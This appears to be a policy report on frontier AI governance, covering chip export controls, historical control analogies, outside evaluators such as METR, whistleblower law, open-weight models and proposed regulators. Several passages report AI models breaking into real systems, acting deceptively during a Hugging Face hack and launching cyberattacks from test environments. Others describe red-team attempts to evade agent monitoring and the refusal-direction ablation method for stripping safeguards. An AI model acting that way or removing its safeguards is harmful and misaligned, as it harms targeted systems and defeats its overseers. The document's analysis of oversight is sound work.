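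Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger might have between 3 and 12 per cent of the American site's capacity. They think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Estimates of total chip production show a wider gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. In testimony to Congress, David Feith, a former US official, noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages.

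Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months, although he thinks the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested a gap of only about four months in cyber operations.

A simple calculation helps to explain why a large lead in hardware turns into a short lead in time. Suppose a country has 1/*R* of its rival's computing power, and that new chips and better algorithms together multiply what it can do by *g* each year. It then reaches the rival's present level after

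log *R* / log *g* years

A laboratory facing a sevenfold gap takes about 11 months to catch up with ninefold annual growth, and about 21 months with threefold growth. Doubling the delay at either growth rate would require a 49-fold gap. These growth rates are examples, and a laboratory can catch up sooner by putting more of its chips into one model or by training on the answers of American models.

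Computing power also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI does more of the work. More chips would then mean more AI researchers running experiments and more AI workers across the economy. If Parrack is right, comparing the best model from each country understates what the controls achieve.

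It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the controls. Huawei was behind Nvidia before 2022, and TSMC would have been difficult to catch even without them. But Huawei cannot buy the best machines or have TSMC make its chips, and both restrictions clearly hold it back. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is about as fast, so that sale would equal roughly 37 Horingers.

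The US government has been undecided about whether to allow such sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for the H200 with case-by-case review. If Chinese companies now catch up with the help of H200s, it will be partly because the US government chose to allow the sales.

### Renting chips that companies cannot import

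Chinese companies have found it easier to rent American chips than to smuggle them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly uses Nvidia's B200 chips this way, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese users will have the equivalent of a million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

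Officials have tried to keep up. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded sellers that they need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a requirement that Tolomia (2026) traces to 2023. The rule on rented chips followed in November. It counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot escape the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, according to Morrison Foerster. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear the chips will be diverted to China, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

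The rule still appears to leave a gap, because it restricts sending chips abroad, but a Chinese company could rent chips located in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage this. It favours the remote-access bill that the House passed in January, which would also make cloud providers check who their customers are.

Nvidia objects that the controls have given foreign competitors the world's second-largest commercial market, and fears the rest of Asia could follow. The company has an interest in selling more chips, but satellite manufacturers made a similar complaint and were partly right. Closing the gap may also have only a limited effect on the spread of Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services now help Chinese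 models reach customers around the world.

### What separates success from failure

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by how much it costs to compete and whether there is a physical object to control. Competing in nuclear technology is expensive and there are physical objects to control, and neither is true of encryption. The table below compares six technologies in a similar way, and its ratings are rough judgements.

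| Technology | Chokepoint | Cost of entry | Civilian use | Ease of copying | Agreement on norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Very high | Moderate, mostly electricity | Hard, even with a design | Strong, but many resent the privilege of five states |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients | Fairly low | Very high for ingredients, almost none for nerve agents | Moderate for a trained chemist | Very strong |
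| Encryption | None | Very low | Very high | Trivial | Weak |
| Pathogens | Samples and laboratories, though some agents occur in nature | Fairly low | High, in medicine and research | Easy, since they reproduce | Strong against weapons, weak on risky research |
| Communications satellites | Some components and rockets | High | High | Hard, but allies could build their own | Weak |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Very high to train, low to run a downloaded model | Very high | Trivial with the weights | Weak |

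A high cost of entry is not enough to make strict control work. Satellites are expensive, but European companies could make them, so American controls drove customers elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did better because most of the important sellers joined. Chemical weapons are fairly cheap, yet governments destroyed them because nearly all agreed that nobody should have them and few expected to need them.

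Agreement can even make up for a missing chokepoint, at least for a while. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Vermeer reports that universities and companies everywhere observed it, although no government forced them. The next year about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the conditions for resuming. The group was small and the questions were mostly technical. Scientists found it much harder to agree on editing human embryos, which also raised ethical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers had known and had not stopped him. A public call in 2023 for a pause in AI development failed almost immediately, and some who signed it carried on with their own work.

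### Whether chips are like uranium

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that chips do not meet this condition because China can learn to make better ones, smugglers already move them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. It also points out that even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If a slightly older model is good enough for business, crime and most military work, keeping the best chips from a rival achieves less.

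The contrast with uranium is partly overstated. AI Frontiers says nuclear technology depends on scarce, concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore. The main obstacle is enriching it, which takes industrial skill, as chipmaking does. Pakistan acquired that skill within about a decade. ASML's chipmaking machines are probably harder to copy than centrifuges, so in this respect chips may be the stronger chokepoint.

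The comparison is weaker once a model is finished. According to work on computing power that Hatz cites, chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a trained model's weights. A stolen or published model can run on any suitable computer, whereas someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb. Vermeer therefore warns against any system that relies heavily on stopping the spread of software or weights. The US government has moved the same way. The November rule formally removed an export control on certain model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

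Vermeer recommends choosing a model of control according to how AI develops. If dangerous AI stays expensive and needs equipment that governments can monitor, an inspectorate like the IAEA might help. If it becomes cheap but stays dangerous, the history of encryption is a reason to avoid heavy-handed restriction, and the history of genetic engineering may be more useful. But an ability can move from the first category to the second within a year, once an open-weight model matches what another developer spent enormous sums to reach, and chip controls can only delay that move.

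### Whether a lockdown could last

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks governments could keep control of AI much longer than they did of encryption. They lost control of encryption because it was so hard to contain, whereas AI companies need huge data centres, constant investment and the government's goodwill. A government could also use the best AI to watch chips, monitor competing projects and extend its lead. Rulers who wanted to stop the printing press had no such advantage, because owning more presses did not help them find other people's.

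This is a serious challenge to the critics because it explains why many past failures might not predict the next case. Events in June 2026 partly support it. Anthropic switched off its main product within hours of receiving a letter, and OpenAI delayed a launch when officials asked.

But Leicht assumes very powerful AI, and his argument works best for companies that the US government can restrain, such as Anthropic. Washington cannot order a Chinese laboratory to withhold its weights, and chip controls have so far held the best Chinese models back by only months. Leicht himself expects that, unless somebody intervenes, today's most dangerous abilities will eventually reach open models that run on consumer hardware. A lasting lockdown would probably require China to cooperate or fall much further behind.

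A lockdown could also last even if it were unwise. Leicht does not welcome the prospect, and he wants Congress, civilian agencies and outside evaluators to share the power. Congress took fourteen years to undo its satellite rule, even though a whole industry complained publicly. If officials had AI that could detect and prevent any attempt to get around a bad rule, they might face even less pressure to correct it.

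### Cases that nobody counts

Critics usually cite encryption and satellites, where controls failed visibly and the industries had money, lawyers and lobbyists to publicise the damage. When a control works, a buyer fails to get a part, and the officials who know may not be free to say so. American control lists contain thousands of entries, from machine tools to night-vision equipment, and almost nobody has written the history of most of them. A fair study would pick entries at random and see what happened to each. Defenders of strict control are selective too, preferring to cite the control of nuclear and chemical weapons rather than the treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

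Even a random sample of technologies could mislead, because governments apply their strictest controls to the most dangerous ones. A strong drug can look harmful for the same reason, since doctors give it to the sickest patients, many of whom die. Bad outcomes under strict control may therefore reflect the technology's danger, and the internet's success under light control may reflect how harmless it looked at first. Vermeer calls the early internet perhaps the best case for leaving governance largely to private organisations, but its designers were not worrying about mass casualties.

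The most basic difficulty is that nobody can test how the twentieth century would have gone without the controls. Hatz notes that researchers who use the nuclear analogy admit this, and that some warn about drawing lessons from a single case. She still defends the comparison because it can be useful even when the technologies differ. For instance, studying why an IAEA for AI might fail has led researchers to look at chips instead of software.

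People also choose comparisons that fit what they already believe about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes one camp that considers AI overhyped, another that expects it to be an ordinary general-purpose technology like electricity, and a third that fears autonomous systems beyond human control. Someone in the second camp will naturally compare AI to encryption, and someone in the third will compare it to nuclear weapons. The Federation asks policymakers to state which historical cases a proposal relies on and what evidence would change their minds.

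Some of that evidence may arrive soon for chip controls. The November rule gives existing data centres until mid-February 2027 to comply. If they do, and officials refuse most of the applications, Chinese laboratories will lose access to much of the capacity they now rent abroad, and their best models should fall further behind over the following year. If the lag stays at a few months despite that loss, the chokepoint is weaker than its defenders think.

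## Oversight by independent outsiders

The inspectors who count nuclear fuel and those who watched workers burn nerve gas came from outside the plants and followed published rules. Critics of treating AI as a security matter want similar scrutiny of AI companies, by people who can also tell the public what they find. They reason that an error survives when the people who could recognise it never see it, when they have something to lose by reporting it, or when nobody has to act on the report.

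Published rules let an outsider tell whether a company has broken them. Evaluators need access to models and records, no stake in the result, and freedom to publish, so that others can check their work as well as the company's. If a company hides something from them, an employee may still reveal it, provided the law protects whistleblowers. An official body then has to respond to what evaluators or employees report. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena evidence and publish its findings but cannot regulate airlines. The Transportation Department must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

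Without a duty to respond, an agency can leave a correct warning unanswered. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson showed publicly that someone could hold a secret key that would let them predict the output of the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST kept recommending the generator for another six years.

### The competition for a new cipher

In the 1990s American banks and government offices still relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed in the 1970s with the NSA's help. The reasons for parts of the design were secret, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Those parts actually protected DES against an attack that academics published only around 1990. But DES's 56-bit keys were too short, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

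NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through a public competition. It announced the plan in January 1997 and called for submissions that September. Anyone in the world could submit a cipher, even though the US government still restricted exports of strong encryption. Entrants had to explain their design choices and promise to charge no royalties if they won.

Fifteen of the 21 entries met the requirements. Their designers then attacked one another's work at public conferences. They had a motive that a government panel would have lacked, because a rival's failure improved their own chances. At the first conference, cryptographers found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, during the meeting where its designers presented it.

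A cipher of this kind scrambles a message in repeated rounds. Analysts usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds, and the number of rounds they can't break is the safety margin. Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had ten rounds in its basic form, and by 2000 the best attacks broke versions with up to seven. Serpent, another of the five finalists, had 32 rounds and attacks reached nine, but it ran much more slowly in software. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published its reasoning. The NSA, which had examined the finalists, later approved the cipher for Top Secret information when used with longer keys.

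The NSA designed Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, in secret. Within months of its declassification in 1998, outside cryptographers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. The full cipher remained unbroken, so the NSA had done competent work. But a company deciding whether to buy Clipper in 1993 could not have known that, or how thin the security margin was.

AI companies are harder to review than ciphers. Reviewers of Rijndael needed only a document that anyone could study at home. To check whether a company controls its models, reviewers need access to the models, the logs of what they did and the staff who run them.

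### HAWK

Public review can also miss a fault for years. HAWK, designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

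Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving its strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and according to PostQuantum.com, its designers withdrew it the next day.

The process worked, since the fault in HAWK came out before anybody depended on the scheme. But the experts had missed it, and this had happened before. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, an encryption candidate that had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. Publishing a design lets people look for faults but does not guarantee that they will find them before the design comes into use. AI makes the search easier for honest reviewers and attackers alike, so a standards body now has a good reason to run such a search before it adopts a design.

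### Asilomar

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 reviewed their field mostly among themselves. They were deciding how to resume recombinant DNA research, the gene-combining experiments they had paused the year before. Paul Berg of Stanford and the other organisers invited scientists almost exclusively. They also admitted a few lawyers, as well as 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

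The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched precautions to each level, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments, including some with highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued similar rules, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

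Critics objected that few outsiders had taken part. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, argued that technicians and others who would bear the risk deserved a say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought that defining the problem as laboratory safety had left it to the people who already ran the laboratories.

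In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave outsiders a larger role. Its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the city made its recommendations law in February 1977. The residents had reached much the same conclusion as the experts. Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with recombinant DNA, and the federal government loosened its rules within a few years. This suggests that the scientists' technical judgement was good, though they could not have been sure of it in 1975. The Cambridge panel shows that consulting outsiders need not have stopped the work.

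### What evaluators have found at AI companies

The best-known outside evaluator of frontier models is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. It tests models before release and reviews the arguments companies make about the models' safety.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case rested on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously well before it replaced the researchers. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested the model was not capable enough.

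That October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different argument, Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were still limited and less because of its training and safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

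METR's next assessment used much more of Anthropic's private data. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

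ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. METR's finding was more qualified. According to Brinsa, most of the staff involved judged that models were likely improving about twice as fast, and only on well-specified tasks.

Preparing material for outside evaluators can also expose errors. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and reported three cases of models breaking into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts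 and found no others as serious.

Some of the evaluators' work has been more adversarial. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that it had run a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and that the testers had again found flaws.

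### Who grants access, and on what terms

The companies decide whether to let any of these evaluators in, and their terms vary a good deal.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators can see | Company's power over publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, August | Mainly one week of activity, to answer seven agreed questions | OpenAI could redact | OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use |
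| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | The internal version of one report | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | METR, which takes no cash from AI companies |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | METR; Anthropic provides equipment and desks |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | METR relies on donors and Goodfire on investors |

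In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had too little time to read all the transcripts, so they used versions of GPT-5.6 to analyse them, although one of these versions had played a minor part in the hack. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed and disclosed this, but could not check every summary.

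Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. Companies including Anthropic had also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not block the six METR employees' conclusions. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), likened the METR employees to examiners who work inside banks. The company gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

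METR had more freedom in its November review than in its October one, but the public saw less of its evidence. The October review drew on a single document, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. The November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used far more private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this would keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

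That is better than cutting material without saying so, but it falls well short of what one of METR's own staff had recommended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish enough for readers to form their own view of the risk. Publishing more would help companies copy each other's safety methods and would expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. It would also bring in outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do. Cotra thinks it is premature to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to test and nobody has settled how to measure the danger. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

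Anthropic's reason for the November cuts is plausible, and advocates of secrecy argue along similar lines. A detailed account of how a company doubled its research speed would help its competitors, including Chinese ones. Evaluators are also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

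RUSI adds that there is no agreement on how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

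*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic had thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

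METR does not seem to be a captive evaluator, since its reviews have repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But in May, October and November it also endorsed the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may be correct, and METR gave its reasons, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust its judgement, so the personal and financial ties matter. Money is a smaller problem than it was, because METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It can now hire, though few people have the necessary skills.

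Other evaluators also have ties to AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they examine, yet it chose Accenture as one of its evaluators, a consulting firm that agreed in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude for clients. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire, a start-up, in 2025.

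An experiment in India suggests that such ties can matter a lot. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the actual pollution was above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some of the factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment needs more qualified evaluators than now exist.

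Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank examiners, who have legal power. METR cannot demand documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were free to drop out partway through its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and a company with something serious to hide can refuse to take part. Legal power is not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and depositors did not know about them because bank examinations are confidential. Publishing the findings might have started the run on the bank sooner, but it would also have put pressure on the managers to fix the problems.

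Leicht wants outside investigators to have subpoena power like the Transportation Safety Board's. He also sees evaluators as a political counterweight to intelligence agencies, which can argue that only they understand the dangers. That argument is harder to maintain if an outside organisation tests models better than the NSA does, but this depends on the agencies letting outsiders see what they are testing.

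### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company never shows evaluators, if they can afford the financial risk. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the company's response. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.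 An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, though many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

Federal law protects an employee who reports securities fraud but generally not one who reports a dangerous AI model that breaks no law. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover AI workers nationwide. The EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

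Classification would leave employees with fewer ways to raise concerns. Someone with a security clearance can complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but may go to prison for giving secrets to a journalist, even if the secrets reveal wrongdoing. Leicht therefore wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those on joint projects, as developers and the government work more closely together.

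### Open-weight models

Researchers with an open-weight model need nobody's permission to study it, and no company can redact what they find. They can also look inside. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). While a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Arditi and colleagues averaged the vectors for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the difference to a length of one. They called this direction *r*. They then removed it from every vector *x* inside the model:

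*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

This largely stopped thirteen open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests and changed little else. A customer using a closed model over the internet could not have done the experiment. Researchers learned from it how shallow the safeguards were, but it also showed everyone else an easy way to remove them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broader case for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful models. They think it is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies, and creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one dominant model would affect everything built on it.

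Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse. A model that helps write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and other systems that have more of it. Open models help because defenders everywhere can use and adapt them. The June order against Anthropic gives this argument some support, since foreign customers lost access to Fable overnight while models they had downloaded kept working.

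The main objection is that a developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Anthropic could switch Fable off and add a new classifier within weeks. If researchers find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, its maker can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one can keep it. Leicht points out that the safeguards that satisfied the government about Fable would not work for open-weight models, because users can remove them with further training.

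A partial remedy is to keep the dangerous knowledge from the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, and hacking skills would be harder to remove because they overlap with ordinary programming.

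The argument for resilience is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A hospital can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its software, perhaps before an attacker exploits them, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. The case for releasing weights is therefore stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could help design a pathogen, and many future models may be able to do both. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that their advice suits a world in which AI develops like earlier technologies, and that people who expect superintelligence soon will see wide access as part of the danger.

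Open weights also allow only one kind of oversight, which is testing the model itself. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat CAISI's public tests of GLM-5.2, while outsiders need Anthropic's permission to run the same tests on Mythos. But nobody can learn from a Chinese model's weights how Anthropic monitors its agents or how fast its research is going. METR had to enter the company's offices to study those questions.

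## Civilian regulators with security duties

METR could study Anthropic's research only because the company gave it access. The NSA can decide which models need a government review, but it does not have to tell the public why. Several proposals, and two institutions already operating in Europe, fall between these arrangements. In each, a civilian body is responsible for examining the most capable models, and in most, officials can act on the findings under published rules.

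The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that others can verify, report on and audit. This works best for rules about procedure. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model before release, or who was able to copy its weights. A judgement that a model is safe enough is much harder to audit, and some of the designs below depend on such a judgement. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* distinguishes three approaches among democracies: Europe's rights-based regulation, America's reliance on markets, and a middle way that Japan began and Canada took up in June 2026. Ranking these from heavy to light would leave out who makes the decision and whether anyone can appeal.

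### A European regulator and a British tester

The European Commission has the strongest civilian powers now in force. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Only the Commission enforces this part of the law, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model, either because the documents don't establish whether the developer complies or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the tests raise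 a serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge decisions in the EU's courts.

These powers suit a slow investigation better than an emergency. The AI Office has to consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe but cannot stop an American company from selling it elsewhere.

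Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. It tests the models that companies agree to share, gives the companies its findings and publishes some of its work. According to Rasser, the institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what the British institute spends.

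Some people think a tester should have no power to punish. LawAI reports that interest groups in Germany want a new AI security institute to stay separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it. A company may well show a tester something it would hide from an agency that could fine it, but it can also refuse to cooperate with a tester that has no such power, as it can with METR. Testing also carries risks. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environments.

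### A statutory review agency

Rasser thinks the US government lacks both a credible evaluator and a law that lets it act on an evaluator's findings. Without such a law, officials use tools like export controls that Congress designed for something else. They may also act on untested claims because they have no evaluator. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, would address only the lack of an evaluator. It would make CAISI the main federal evaluator, but CAISI could not block a release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

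Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency around CAISI's staff. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have outsiders validate the results and write up its findings. If someone reported an acute threat from a model already on sale, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to give the company a full written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed that deadline.

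The remedies would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to patch the model and monitor its use.
- If a model gave moderate help to criminals, the agency could limit who has access and require more detailed logs.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency could restrict the model until the developer fixed them.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

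The agency would have its own secure computers for classified work and would borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, so civilians would make the decision with help from people who know what foreign hackers can do. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. He hopes allies will accept the agency's reviews in place of their own, starting with the ten governments in CAISI's international network. They would have more reason to if the agency published its findings and the courts could overturn its decisions.

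### The bills in Congress

None of the main American bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending in January will lapse.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have given CAISI a statutory basis. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that on 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from this draft. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

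Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a review dated 4 December, counts it as one of three serious proposals, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before every release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

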